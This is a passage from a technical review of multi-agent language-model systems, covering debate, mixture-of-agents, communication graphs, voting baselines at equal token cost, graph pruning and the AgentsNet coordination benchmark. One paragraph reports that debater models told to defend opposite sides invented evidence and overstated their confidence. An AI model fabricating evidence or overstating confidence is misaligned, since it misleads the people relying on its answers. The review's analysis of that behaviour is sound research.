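Over five rounds of debate on the full graph, the average accuracy of individual Qwen agents barely changed on several benchmarks. It stayed at 80.2% on professional medicine and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The formal logic test has 126 questions, so if the share of correct agents typically shifts by about 0.3 on a question, chance would move the average by only about 3 points. A fall of nearly 9 points therefore suggests that the exchange did harm. The accuracy of the agents' vote on formal logic also fell, from 54.0% to 47.6%.

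These figures may also omit the largest change in accuracy. Choi and colleagues number the independent answers as round 0, but their table of average accuracy starts at round 1. Single copies of Qwen scored 81.4% on arithmetic and 87.1% on GSM8K, while the agents in the table scored 54.0% and 77.4% in round 1. If the single copies are a fair guide to the agents' first answers, arithmetic accuracy fell by 27 points in the first exchange and stayed flat afterwards.

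A more direct check supports the theorem. On formal logic with the sparse graph, the researchers ran each of three debate rounds five times from the same starting point, for both models. In all six comparisons, the average result was within about 2 points of the accuracy before the round. The martingale is a reasonable approximation for some debates, and where the Qwen agents departed from it most, they got worse.

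Debate can also help in one study and hurt in another on the same benchmark. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that debate always lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, but Choi and colleagues found that Qwen agents scored 85.7% after two rounds on the full graph, compared with 83.0% for the vote.

### Agents that can check what they read

In the model, every answer counts as one ball in the urn, so a wrong answer with an obvious slip in the working has as much influence as a right answer with a sound solution. This assumption fails when agents can check an argument, because correct agents should then persuade others more often than mistaken ones. It also fails when an agent brings new information, such as a search result, that makes the correct answer easier to recognise.

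Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple formula for the balance. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, the expected change is

(1 − p)a − pb

The change is positive only if p is below a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. A group that starts at 60% gains 6 points in the first round, and one that starts at 85% loses 4. The same agents with the same prompts can gain from debate on hard questions and lose on easy ones, and a benchmark average can hide both effects. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same however many other agents are right, which is unlikely in practice.

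Choi and colleagues base their remedies on the same idea, that debate needs a bias towards correct answers. They first tested a version that is impossible in practice, in which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average to as much as 83.6%. Some of that gain is automatic, since an agent that keeps guessing between two options will eventually pick the right one and keep it.

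Their usable remedies substitute the previous round's majority answer for the right answer, which is unknown in practice. In one, an agent whose answer matches the majority keeps it. In the other, each agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise writes a new one. Both improved on ordinary debate, but they averaged 74% to 76%, slightly below the 76.9% that Qwen reached by voting without debate. They seem to help by making agents less likely to abandon the majority answer during debate.

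Other researchers try to make the agents better judges of what they read. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the discussion to the belief update, proves that belief in the correct answer drifts upwards if the critique favours that answer, and trains models to produce such critiques. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses agents' confidence to adjust the debate, which produces an upward drift if agents are more confident when they are right. More varied first answers raise the starting chance of success but don't create a drift. The condition on confidence may be hard to meet, since Bause and colleagues found that confident agents are influential whether or not they are right. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) instead gives forecasting agents different information.

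### Self-MoA: six drafts from one model

A similar doubt is whether mixture-of-agents needs drafts from different models. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) took six drafts from WizardLM-2 8x22B, the best single model in the original system, and had Qwen1.5-110B merge them. This method, which they call Self-MoA, scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% when six different models wrote the drafts. The result shows that several samples from a good model can replace a mix of models, but not that exchange is useless, since an aggregator still reads all the drafts.

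This seems to contradict Wang, Wang and colleagues, who found that six different models beat six drafts from one model. Li, Lin and colleagues suspect that the earlier paper used a weaker model for the single-model drafts. Scores in the earlier paper support them, since the mixture beat six drafts from Qwen1.5-110B but lost to six from WizardLM. The disagreement is mostly about which single model makes a fair comparison. Self-MoA's lead would be 4.4 points instead of 6.6 if measured against the 61.3% that the earlier paper reported for the mixture.

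To explain the result, Li, Lin and colleagues built about 70 sets of six drafts by combining three small models at different temperatures. One model was best at general knowledge (MMLU), one at predicting what short programs do (CRUX) and one at mathematics (MATH). Quality q is the average accuracy of the models that wrote the drafts. Diversity d is the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different drafts there are among the six. They then fitted the merged answer's accuracy t to

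t = αq + βd + γ

with q and d rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation.

| Benchmark | Gain from one unit of quality (points) | Gain from one unit of diversity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Quality and diversity both help, but quality helps more. Adding a weaker model usually increases diversity but lowers quality. On CRUX, adding one unit of diversity while losing half a unit of quality would lower accuracy by about 0.9 points.

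When Self-MoA used the best model for each benchmark, it beat all 13 mixtures tested, though it led the best mixture on MMLU by only 0.1 points. Merging added almost nothing on MATH, where the mathematics model scored 69.6% alone and 69.8% when it merged three of its own drafts (its context was too short for the usual six).

Mixing models won in a few narrow cases. On a test that combined all three benchmarks, no single model was best at everything, and two mixtures of the programming and mathematics models beat six drafts from the programming model by 0.17 and 0.35 points, margins small enough to be chance. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B had almost equal MMLU scores on their own. Three drafts from each gave 70.7%, better than six from Qwen2 (69.0%) but worse than six from Llama (71.3%). With scores that close, a designer couldn't have known in advance that Llama would be the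 better choice. Mixing is therefore a reasonable hedge when it is unclear which model will write the most useful drafts.

### The interaction tax

Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) argue in *The Interaction Tax* that different models find different solutions, but lose this advantage when they read one another's complete work. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimisation tasks, such as packing circles into a square or finding a short route between cities. A program scored each solution, with 0 for a trivial one and 1 for the best known. All designs had the same limits on tokens and time.

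The table shows how much each design's average score over eight tasks changed compared with the same agents working independently.

| Design | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent revises the previous one's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| Solve, review and refine | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Mixture-of-agents | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Reading full solutions helped teams made up of copies of one model but hurt mixed teams. Mixture-of-agents did not show this loss, and Ann and colleagues attribute this to its proposers not reading one another's drafts.

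The evidence that debate harms mixed teams is weaker than the table suggests. Almost all of the loss comes from circle packing, where debate lowered the mixed team's score by 0.60 and the single-model team's by 0.52. Without that task, debate raised the single-model team's score by about 0.09 and made no difference to the mixed team's. The main results also come from only five runs per task. According to the appendix, the paper's headline measure of convergence, a fall in the average distance between solutions from 0.315 to 0.229, compares mixture-of-agents before and after merging, so it isn't evidence about debate.

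The benefit of mixing models also depends on the task. In an experiment on three tasks, mixed teams scored 0.188 higher than single-model teams, but the gap was only 0.014 without one of the tasks, a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On that problem, GPT-4o submitted the same simple solution every time, and that solution scored better than the other two models' usual ones.

In a comparison by Ann and colleagues, no multi-agent design beat the best single-agent method on average. The comparison was demanding because they picked the best of three single-agent methods separately for each task.

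### The reasoning trap

A debate can also keep the right answer while the reasons for it get worse. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, proves a limit on how much agents' outputs can reveal about the evidence they started with. If E is the evidence and Oₜ is everything the agents write in round t, then

I(E; Oₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E; Oₜ)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The result holds if agents see the evidence only at the start and each round depends only on the one before. Each round is then like a copy of a copy, which can lose details of the original but can't recover them.

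The theorem's conditions exclude many ordinary debates, such as those where every prompt repeats the question and source documents, which gives agents the evidence again each round. Even where the conditions hold, debate can improve an answer, because the theorem concerns evidence rather than accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a related result for agents that all receive the same input, and points out that a model with limited reasoning ability can still benefit from more computation on the same facts.

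GPT-4o checked 300 scientific claims against research abstracts. Shin split each response into separate statements and scored how well the abstracts supported them, from 0 to 1. A single answer scored 0.349. One debate design kept 88% of the single answer's accuracy but lost 43% of its support score. A procedure that went back to the abstracts at every step scored 0.343, compared with 0.308 for a similar one that didn't.

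The most striking result, a support score of 0.006 for debate with a majority vote, is mostly due to the output format, because the system returned a verdict of about 30 characters with almost no reasoning to check. Its accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 58.8% for a single answer. The comparison between the two checking procedures is better evidence, and it suggests that including the source material in every round's prompt is a simple precaution for any communication graph.

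### Wrong starts, different models and longer tasks

Defenders of exchange point to debates in which every agent starts wrong and the group ends up right, as in the example of Carla's download and a similar recovery in chemistry described by Pappu and colleagues. Voting on the first answers can't correct a mistake that all the agents share. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) makes this point with a mathematical model in which parallel samples beat longer reasoning with the same compute only if the agents' shared failures stay below a threshold. In the urn model, a unanimous wrong start makes the correct answer less likely in the next round, so these recoveries are evidence that agents sometimes do more than count answers. But individual examples don't show how often groups recover, and the formula with a and b implies that frequent losses elsewhere can cancel out the recoveries.

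The theorem and most of the experiments in *Debate or Vote* also concern copies of one model. To add variety, Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and programmer. Debate beat the vote on professional medicine by 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272, but the vote still won easily on GSM8K.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of different models on finding mistakes in other models' responses. The two models often missed different mistakes. A judge who always sided with whichever model was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone. Ordinary debate didn't achieve this reduction. Debaters who had to defend opposite sides invented evidence and overstated their confidence, while those who sought agreement dropped important objections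 and ended up near the average of the two models.

In their own method, Chen, Niu and colleagues have the debaters supply what the other has missed, admit weaknesses in their own case and support claims with quotations, which software checks for an exact match with the source. They report that this beat both self-consistency and voting with the same number of tokens. The result is good evidence that exchange can help a mixed pair, but every test used the same simple graph of two debaters and a judge. The gain came from changing what the agents wrote to each other, so it doesn't support spending more effort on the choice of graph.

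Voting also can't be used for many longer tasks, such as writing essays or programs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests that the fair comparison for these tasks is a single model call that merges several independent drafts, using as many tokens as the debate. Choi and colleagues tried debate on news summaries and scored the best agent in each round by how many words its summary shared with a reference. The score rose only from 0.269 to 0.283 over three rounds, although shared words are a crude measure of summary quality.

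Tasks with explicit rules show more clearly when exchange helps. In one task used by Ann and colleagues, agents had to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. Mixed-model debates produced a valid solution in all ten runs, and single-model debates in only two. An overweight knapsack is easy to spot and to fix by removing an item. In another task, agents had to choose numbers from 1 to 100 so that no three were evenly spaced. Violations of this rule are much harder to find, and mixed-model debates failed in all ten runs, while single-model debates succeeded in six.

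## Do adaptive graphs beat simple rules at the same cost?

Papers that introduce an adaptive graph usually report that it beats fixed designs, often by several points. But the new system also tends to differ from those designs in its prompts, number of rounds and way of reaching a final answer. The experiments with voting suggest that copies of one model gain little from reading one another, so some of the reported gains may come from these other differences rather than from the graph.

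### What a fair comparison holds equal

To measure what an informed choice of connections adds, a researcher should compare it with an uninformed choice and keep everything else the same:

- Agents and prompts. Both systems need the same models, roles and tools, and the same final step for settling on one answer.
- Messages read. Each agent should read equally many messages in both systems, or the test mixes the choice of peers with the effect of density.
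- Rounds. If one system can stop early, the other should have the same option.
- Tokens. The count should include any router, judge or manager.
- Training data. If one method learns from sample questions, the simple rule should get them too, for example to pick the best of three fixed graphs.

No experiment can match every resource at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. Researchers should declare in advance which of these they match, and then apply a one-sided rule. Suppose a debate scores 80% with 10,000 tokens per question. A vote that scores 80% with 6,000 tokens rules out a gain from debate, because it does as well with fewer tokens. If the vote scores only 78% with 6,000 tokens, the comparison is inconclusive, since a larger vote might catch up. To show a gain, the debate has to beat a vote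 that uses at least 10,000 tokens.

For K agents on a full graph over T rounds, the number of independent answers that cost as much as the debate is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 10 + 10 = 20. By this measure, the vote of five answers in the experiments by Choi and colleagues used about a quarter of the tokens of a two-round debate. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave voting as many tokens as debate on MMLU-Pro, debate scored 1.5 points lower, and mixture-of-agents didn't beat the vote either. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) also finds that self-consistency does at least as well as debate on a matched budget.

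The number of connections in a graph is a poor guide to how many tokens it uses. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) estimates that a connection uses about twice as many tokens as the message contains, because one agent writes the message and another reads it. But in *Codebook Agent*'s experiments, graphs with more connections tended to use fewer tokens (a correlation of about −0.4), because agents that read less wrote longer answers. On MATH, a chain used 2.9 times as many tokens as a full graph. The earlier tests of sparse rings avoided this problem by limiting answers to 100 words. In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), a ring saved few tokens with GPT and Gemini agents because it needed extra rounds, as did the sparse groups of Han and colleagues.

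Systems with the same token budget can still do different amounts of work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matches systems by requested thinking budget, because the token counts reported for Gemini 2.5 Flash were unreliable. With a budget of 100 tokens, a single agent wrote 138 visible words and scored 33.3%, while a sequence of agents wrote 527 and scored 46.2%. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent still wrote far less but scored higher, at 55.1% compared with 50.7%.

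### How recent papers compare their systems

Jiang and colleagues compare Agent Q-Mix with twelve alternatives, but not with random connections or a vote. Their results also suggest that something other than the graph has a large effect. With GPT-OSS-120B, AutoGen, whose structure the paper describes as fixed, beat the best earlier adaptive method by about 8 points on average. LangGraph, another fixed framework, scored 91.4% on MMLU-Pro with Gemini but 45.9% with a model that scored 74.3% alone. Differences this large probably come from prompts or answer extraction.

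*Codebook Agent* reports an average of 84.6% for its system over six benchmarks, compared with 79.8% for debate and 78.9% for a vote that isn't matched for cost. A more controlled test in the same paper varied only the graph. The best of three fixed graphs (full, chain and star) came within 1.4 points of every generated graph at a similar token cost, and on MATH the full graph beat all the generated ones. Most of the 4.8-point lead over debate therefore probably comes from something other than giving each question its own graph.

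This comparison slightly favors fixed graphs, because the best of the three was chosen after the scores were known. The full graph scored highest on MATH, the star on HumanEval and the chain on MMLU, so a designer would have to run sample questions to find the right one. The system itself runs 50 training questions on six graphs per benchmark. In this test, its informed choice from a short list of candidate graphs mainly saved tokens. Choosing at random from that list changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points but used 35% more tokens on GSM8K (1,249 instead of 927).

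DyTopo's comparison is better in one respect, because it includes random graphs of the same density, but it too lacks a voting baseline at equal cost.

### Eight agents with two peers each

Wang and colleagues come closest to a fair test of routing. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini answer independently. In every later round, each agent reads the latest answers of two others and writes a new one. A full debate lasts 14 rounds, and the majority answer wins. The main versions differ only in how the system picks the two peers:

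- Ring: the same two neighbours every time.
- Small-world: one permanent neighbour and one agent drawn at random each round.
- Random distinct peers: two different agents drawn afresh each round, who may come up again later.
- Uncertainty-guided: one of the three rules above, depending on how unsettled the group is.
- Learned: connections that an adaptation of AgentPrune learns from separate questions.

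Two further versions switch between rules, one on a preset schedule and the other at random. For the uncertainty-guided version, the system calculates

U = H / (2 log n) + c / 2

where c is the share of agents that have just changed their answer and H is the entropy of the answers. H is 0 if all n agents agree and log n if they all differ, so U lies between 0 and 1. Below 1/3 the system uses the ring, above 2/3 it uses random peers, and in between it uses the small-world rule. Suppose five agents answer A, two answer B and one answers C, and three of the eight have just changed their minds. Then U is about 0.22 + 0.19 = 0.41, and the system uses the small-world rule.

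The five benchmarks are ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA (both school science), GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 76.3 | 57,300 |
| Small-world | 77.1 | 57,500 |
| Random distinct peers | 76.9 | 57,400 |
| Switching on a schedule | 75.7 | 57,400 |
| Switching at random | 75.9 | 57,500 |
| Uncertainty-guided | 76.5 | 57,300 |
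| Learned | 76.3 | 57,600 |
| Random peers, stopping at round 3 | 77.3 | 12,400 |
| Random peers, stopping when the majority is stable | 76.1 | 13,800 |
| Random peers, stopping when U is also low | 77.2 | 18,600 |
| Uncertainty-guided, stopping when U is also low | 76.8 | 18,800 |

All seven full-length versions scored within 1.4 points of one another. Judging by the run-to-run variation on each benchmark, the best and worst of seven equally good methods would typically differ by 1.4 to 1.8 points by chance. Uncertainty-guided routing was best on GSM8K (93.3%) and learned connections were best on MMLU-Pro (66.7%), but neither lead carried over to the other benchmarks.

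Answers spread faster when agents exchange them with random peers than when they pass them around a ring. After two exchanges, an agent on the ring has received information, directly or through others, from four of the other seven agents. With random peers, the average is about 5.2. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) similarly attributes shorter paths between agents to random shortcuts.

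Random peers also change every round, so this rule produces a run-time topology. Comparing it with learned and uncertainty-guided connections therefore tests whether the choice of peers has to be informed, not whether the graph should stay fixed. The comparison between random peers and the ring is relevant to that second question, and they differed by only 0.6 points.

### When to stop

Ending the debate at round 3 cut token use by almost four fifths without lowering average accuracy. Changing the routing in this experiment did not noticeably reduce token use, because every agent always read two messages.

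The adaptive stopping rules didn't improve on a fixed limit, but they couldn't have saved tokens in this comparison because they end the debate only after the majority answer has survived two successive updates, which is round 3 at the earliest. On ScienceQA, where stopping was easy, they used almost the same number of tokens as the fixed limit. On GPQA, the rule that also requires a low U used twice as many tokens (38,300 instead of 19,200) and reached 44.0% accuracy instead of 43.3%. A rule that could stop after round 1 when all eight agents agree might use fewer tokens than either the fixed limit or these adaptive rules.

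Wang and colleagues repeated four of the versions with other models on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and GPQA. The averages over the three tests are:

| Model | Ring (%) | Uncertainty-guided (%) | Random peers (%) | Random peers to round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.0 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 83.3 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.9 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

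Neither the ring nor uncertainty-guided routing clearly beat random peers in any of the twelve combinations of model and test, and random peers did not consistently beat either of them. Stopping at round 3 gave the highest average for three of the four models. The exception was GPT-4.1, which scored 96.0% on GSM8K after 14 rounds but 91.3% after three.

Harder tasks may need more rounds of discussion. When Lu and colleagues made DyTopo run for a fixed number of rounds, accuracy peaked at five rounds on HumanEval and nine on MATH-500. Their agents had different roles, so later rounds could include checking and repair as well as more voting among similar answers.

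### How much weight the random-peer result can bear

The scores are noisy, so a real advantage of a point or two for informed routing could easily go unnoticed. Results on individual benchmarks often varied by 2 to 5 points between runs. For example, random peers to round 3 scored 43.3% on GPQA in the main experiment and 48.7% in the repeat with the same model. Wang and colleagues don't state how many questions they used, but most of their scores fit three runs of 50 questions, even though they report five runs.

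When the agents are identical, there is also little to learn about which ones should be connected. If agents 3 and 5 are copies with the same prompt, their messages are equally useful on average, so any preference that training finds between them is noise. *Codebook Agent* similarly notes that a graph neural network that scores graphs by averaging the agents' profiles gives every graph the same score when all the profiles are the same.

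The learned version isn't a full test of AgentPrune either. Wang and colleagues kept its way of learning weights but fixed the number of incoming messages at two and left out connections within a round. These changes make the comparison fairer but remove AgentPrune's main way of saving tokens, which is deleting connections. Uncertainty-guided routing is also a limited form of adaptation. It responds to how much the group disagrees, but not to what a particular agent has written, which DyTopo uses, or to how confident that agent is, which PEAR uses.

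All five tests have short answers, so they suit voting. But the results don't include a vote on the first-round answers, so we can't tell whether the two exchanges before round 3 helped. If rounds 2 to 14 each used about the same number of tokens, the first round used about 4,200. The 12,400 tokens used for three rounds would then be enough for a vote among about 24 independent answers, a baseline the results don't include.

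The GPT-5.6 Luna results need particular caution. Luna scored below GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge, which is strange for a much newer model. It also used only about 240 tokens per call there, including the question and the two answers it read. The agents can't have shown one another much reasoning, so this is a weak test of whether strong models benefit from choosing whose reasoning to read.

### Cutting down a learned graph

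Another way to test adaptive graphs is to remove parts of them and see what they lose. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with Qwen3-8B agents. For each connection e in a graph G, they ran the team five times with the connection and five times without it, then calculated

uₑ = max(0, Q(G) − Q(G without e))

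where Q is the share of correct answers. They gave this 80% of the weight in a connection's final value. The other 20% reflects how much more the team's answers varied when the connection was missing. A small network learned from 40 questions per benchmark to predict which connections and agents to keep, so it doesn't need to repeat these runs for new questions.

The table shows what happened to G-Designer's graphs, averaged over six benchmarks.

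| Connections removed | Agents removed | Accuracy (%) | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 89.63 | – |
| 25% | none | 90.05 | −1.7% |
| 50% | none | 89.77 | −2.2% |
| 75% | none | 90.13 | −5.3% |
| 25% | 20% | 90.71 | −25.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 89.01 | −23.3% |
| 25% | 40% | 88.71 | −42.6% |

Removing three quarters of the connections did not lower average accuracy, so G-Designer had evidently kept many that its agents didn't need. But this saved few tokens, because every remaining agent still wrote a full answer. Nearly all of the 25% token saving came from removing agents. The method rounds up, so removing "20%" of agents means removing one from a team of four or five, which would be expected to cut token use by about a fifth to a quarter whatever the graph.

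The gain of 1.09 points is less certain than the saving. It includes about three more correct answers out of 124 on HumanEval and two out of 153 on MMLU, and it comes from the best of six settings tested on the same benchmarks. Li, He and colleagues then applied this setting to three other learned designers, including AgentPrune, and average accuracy rose by 0.44 to 0.58 points while token use fell by 20% to 26%. These results suggest that learned graphs can lose an agent and some connections without losing accuracy.

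Suwannapichat, Changaival and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design*, found that ARG-Designer also used more tokens than it needed. They added a reward for compact graphs and cut token use by 20.5% at about the same accuracy. Much of the excess in these systems probably exists because the original training did little to discourage it.

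Random cuts were less successful. When Li, He and colleagues randomly deleted between 5% and 80% of G-Designer's connections, most of the cuts lowered accuracy on MMLU and HumanEval. This is evidence that an informed choice of connections helps, at least in teams whose members have different roles. It conflicts with the planted-answer tests by Shen and colleagues, in which learned graphs did no better than random ones. However, the random cuts left every agent in place, so they don't show whether removing a random agent would have worked as well as removing the one the network picked.

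One of the paper's examples shows how easily chance can look like an effect of the graph. The question asks how many apps Dave deleted if he started with 59 files and 15 apps and has 30 files and 12 apps left. In the original run, an agent called the mathematical analyst took 59 as the number of apps and answered 47, and two agents that read its answer repeated it. After the method removed one of those two agents, the group correctly answered 3. But the analyst itself made no mistake in the second run, and the removal can't have caused that, because the analyst read only the question in both runs.

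Before any pruning, learned graph designs did only slightly better than simple ones in the study. Four learned designers averaged 88.0% to 89.6%, while five simple graphs (full, random, layered, chain and star) averaged 87.8% to 88.9%, and self-consistency averaged 88.8%. The pruning method raised the layered graph to 89.4%, almost as high as G-Designer without pruning.

The token savings also exclude the tokens used in preparation. If a graph has six connections, as in the paper's worked examples, preparing on 40 questions with ten runs per connection takes 2,400 runs of the whole team for each benchmark. If each later question uses a quarter fewer tokens, the team would have to answer about 9,600 questions to offset the tokens used in those runs.

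### What would reconcile the results

The best evidence that informed connections help is that DyTopo beat a random graph of equal density in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In eight of them, the random graph did worse than four agents that never communicated. Wang and colleagues, however, found that choosing peers at random worked as well as any other rule.

Whether the agents have different roles could explain much of this conflict. DyTopo's tester needs the developer's code, and a random graph may send it the researcher's notes instead. But eight identical solvers all offer each other roughly the same kind of help. Task difficulty probably also matters, because no choice of connections can improve the result on the easy tasks that *Graph-GRPO* describes.

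Some of DyTopo's lead may come from tuning the number of rounds as well as the threshold. With the model MiMo-V2-Flash, its headline scores on HumanEval and MATH-500 equal its highest scores across the numbers of rounds tested. The random graph stopped at five rounds on HumanEval. If it also stopped at five on MATH-500 while DyTopo could continue to nine, the extra rounds may explain part of the 8.6-point difference there.

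*QueenBee* (2026) reports that, on a task scored by numerical error, its selected graphs had 14% to 56% less error than the best fixed graph across several models. The reduction was 56%, 43% and 31% in three runs with GPT-4o, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Selecting the best of several generated graphs also favours the method unless the final score comes from new questions. Fan and colleagues report that TodyComm beat its baselines on five benchmarks, but it is built for groups whose members can become unreliable. Choosing which agents to ignore should matter more in those groups than among eight equally reliable copies.

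A decisive experiment would compare three versions of DyTopo with the same team of specialists, manager and option to stop early. The first would connect agents by matching needs to offers, the second would draw the same number of connections at random, and the third would use a fixed graph based on roles, with the researcher's work going to the developer and the developer's code to the tester. The researchers would set every threshold on separate questions and add a baseline that uses the same number of tokens on independent attempts, then picks an answer by a vote or a software test. If matching still won by several points, tracking the agents' current needs would be worthwhile. The designer would only need to know the roles if the fixed graph did as well as matching.

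## When agents hold different information

DyTopo's tester can't check code until the developer sends it. In most of the research described so far, agents don't depend on each other this way, because every agent gets the whole question. An agent could answer a GSM8K or MMLU question without reading any messages, since they add only other agents' solutions and opinions. A poorly chosen graph then lowers accuracy slightly or not at all.

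Connections matter more when agents start with different facts or work on different parts of a job. Suppose only one of six agents has read the document containing a company's sales figures. The others can't calculate the company's growth until they receive the figures, however well they reason. A vote won't help, because five of the six would be guessing. The argument that exchanging messages leaves expected accuracy unchanged doesn't apply here, because it assumes that agents start with the same beliefs.

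### One fact and six agents

Suppose an agent that knows the fact includes it in its next message with probability 0.8. On a two-way ring of six, agent D sits opposite A, three exchanges away. The fact reaches D by a given route only if A and the two agents in between all include it, which happens 0.8³ = 51% of the time. D has two routes, but both begin with the same message from A, so the chance that at least one works is 0.8 × (1 − 0.36²) = 70%.

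The table compares this with other graphs. The layered graph has three agents in the first layer, two in the second and one that writes the final answer.

| Graph | Exchanges needed to reach the farthest agent | Chance that the fact arrives by then |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 80% |
| Ring, two-way | 3 | 70% |
| Ring, one-way | 5 | 33% |
| Layered, from first layer to final writer | 2 | 77% |

The full graph's advantage is larger than the table suggests. In the three exchanges the two-way ring needs, A could send the fact directly to D three times, and D would miss it less than 1% of the time if the omissions were independent. But even a full graph can lose information when the answer depends on many facts. If each of the six agents holds one needed fact, a given agent has all six after one exchange only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time.

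The layered graph does well here because the final writer only has to collect facts. It does badly when an earlier agent needs information from a later one to know what to look for. Suppose a first-layer agent holds a telephone directory and a second-layer agent knows whose number the user wants. Without a return path, the second agent can't ask for that number, so the first has to send the whole directory or guess which entry matters.

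### Coordination among up to 100 agents

AgentsNet is a benchmark in which no agent can see the whole problem. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, took its five tasks from the theory of distributed computing, which studies how separate computers cooperate. Each agent knows the number of agents and the names of its own neighbours, and it can write a different message to each neighbour in every round. The tasks are:

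- Colouring: each agent picks a group that none of its neighbours is in.
- Matching: agents form pairs with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours remain.
- Vertex cover: the group selects coordinators so that every connection has a coordinator at one end or both, with no coordinator to spare.
- Leader election: exactly one agent declares itself leader.
- Consensus: all agents choose the same value, 0 or 1.

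Colouring and matching depend mostly on an agent's neighbourhood. Leader election and consensus involve the whole group, so the number of rounds they need grows with the graph's diameter D, the number of steps between the two agents farthest apart. Grötschla and colleagues allow 2D + 1 rounds for these two tasks, enough for a message to cross the graph and a reply to come back.

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compares graphs on these tasks while keeping the model and prompts fixed. It tests groups of 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents on six kinds of graph: small-world, scale-free (with a few highly connected hubs), Delaunay (which links agents that are close together on a map), a chain, a hierarchy and the full graph.

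Agents reached consensus consistently only with the full graph, which also used the fewest resources for large groups. The table shows the consensus runs with 100 agents.

| Graph | Rounds | Tokens | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 2.6 million | 922 |
| Scale-free | 11 | 5.7 million | 733 |
| Hierarchy | 15 | 8.3 million | 959 |
| Small-world | 15 | 10.7 million | 1,010 |
| Delaunay | 19 | 18.3 million | 1,400 |

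A round on the full graph used about 870,000 tokens, compared with 520,000 on the scale-free graph, but the full graph ran for far fewer rounds. Orogat and colleagues left out the chain for groups of 50 and 100 because it needed more than 40 rounds. The full graph has D = 1, so the formula 2D + 1 limits it to three rounds, and the fact that it ran for three doesn't show that its agents agreed quickly. The round counts for the other graphs also look like their limits.

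Full connection didn't help with everything. In matching with 50 agents, the full graph scored 0.24, compared with 0.68 for the scale-free graph and 0.80 for the hierarchy. An agent with 49 possible partners has many more ways to propose to someone who has chosen somebody else. Leader election on the full graph worked only in very small groups. Orogat and colleagues recommend full or nearly full graphs for electing a leader, but their results don't support this.

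Orogat and colleagues explain the failures to reach consensus by saying that sparse graphs leave agents in clusters that can't merge. This can't be the whole explanation, because 2D + 1 rounds give every message time to reach every agent. The choice of model also matters. In the original tests by Grötschla and colleagues, on 27 small-world, scale-free and Delaunay graphs with 4 to 16 agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached consensus every time, and four of the other eight models did so in at least 92% of runs. Strong models can therefore agree on graphs of this size without every agent being connected to every other. Orogat and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

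Consensus is also an imperfect test of whether agents receive each other's information. The agents don't have to discover a particular value, so a group whose members all happened to prefer 1 would succeed without exchanging any messages.

In the agents' messages, Grötschla and colleagues found other reasons for failure. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a plan without telling their neighbours. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success on all five tasks fell to nearly zero at 100 agents. Part of this drop comes from strict scoring, which fails the whole group if one agent is wrong. If each of 100 agents were independently right 97% of the time, all of them would be right in only 5% of runs.

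### Reading past the nearest neighbour

A full graph avoids relay loss by removing the relays, but agents then have to read everything. Multi-Order Communication (MOC), the method of Guan and colleagues, is a compromise for groups that take turns within a round. For each agent, it takes these steps:

1. It collects the original answers of agents one and two steps upstream and places the more distant ones first.
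2. If there are M answers, it allows ⌊M/2⌋ + 2 messages in the prompt. Eight answers have to become six messages, while four can stay as they are.
3. To get down to the limit, it finds the pairs of answers that are most similar in meaning. A small language model writes five merged versions of each pair, and the method keeps the version closest to the two originals.
4. The agent reads the resulting messages and answers.

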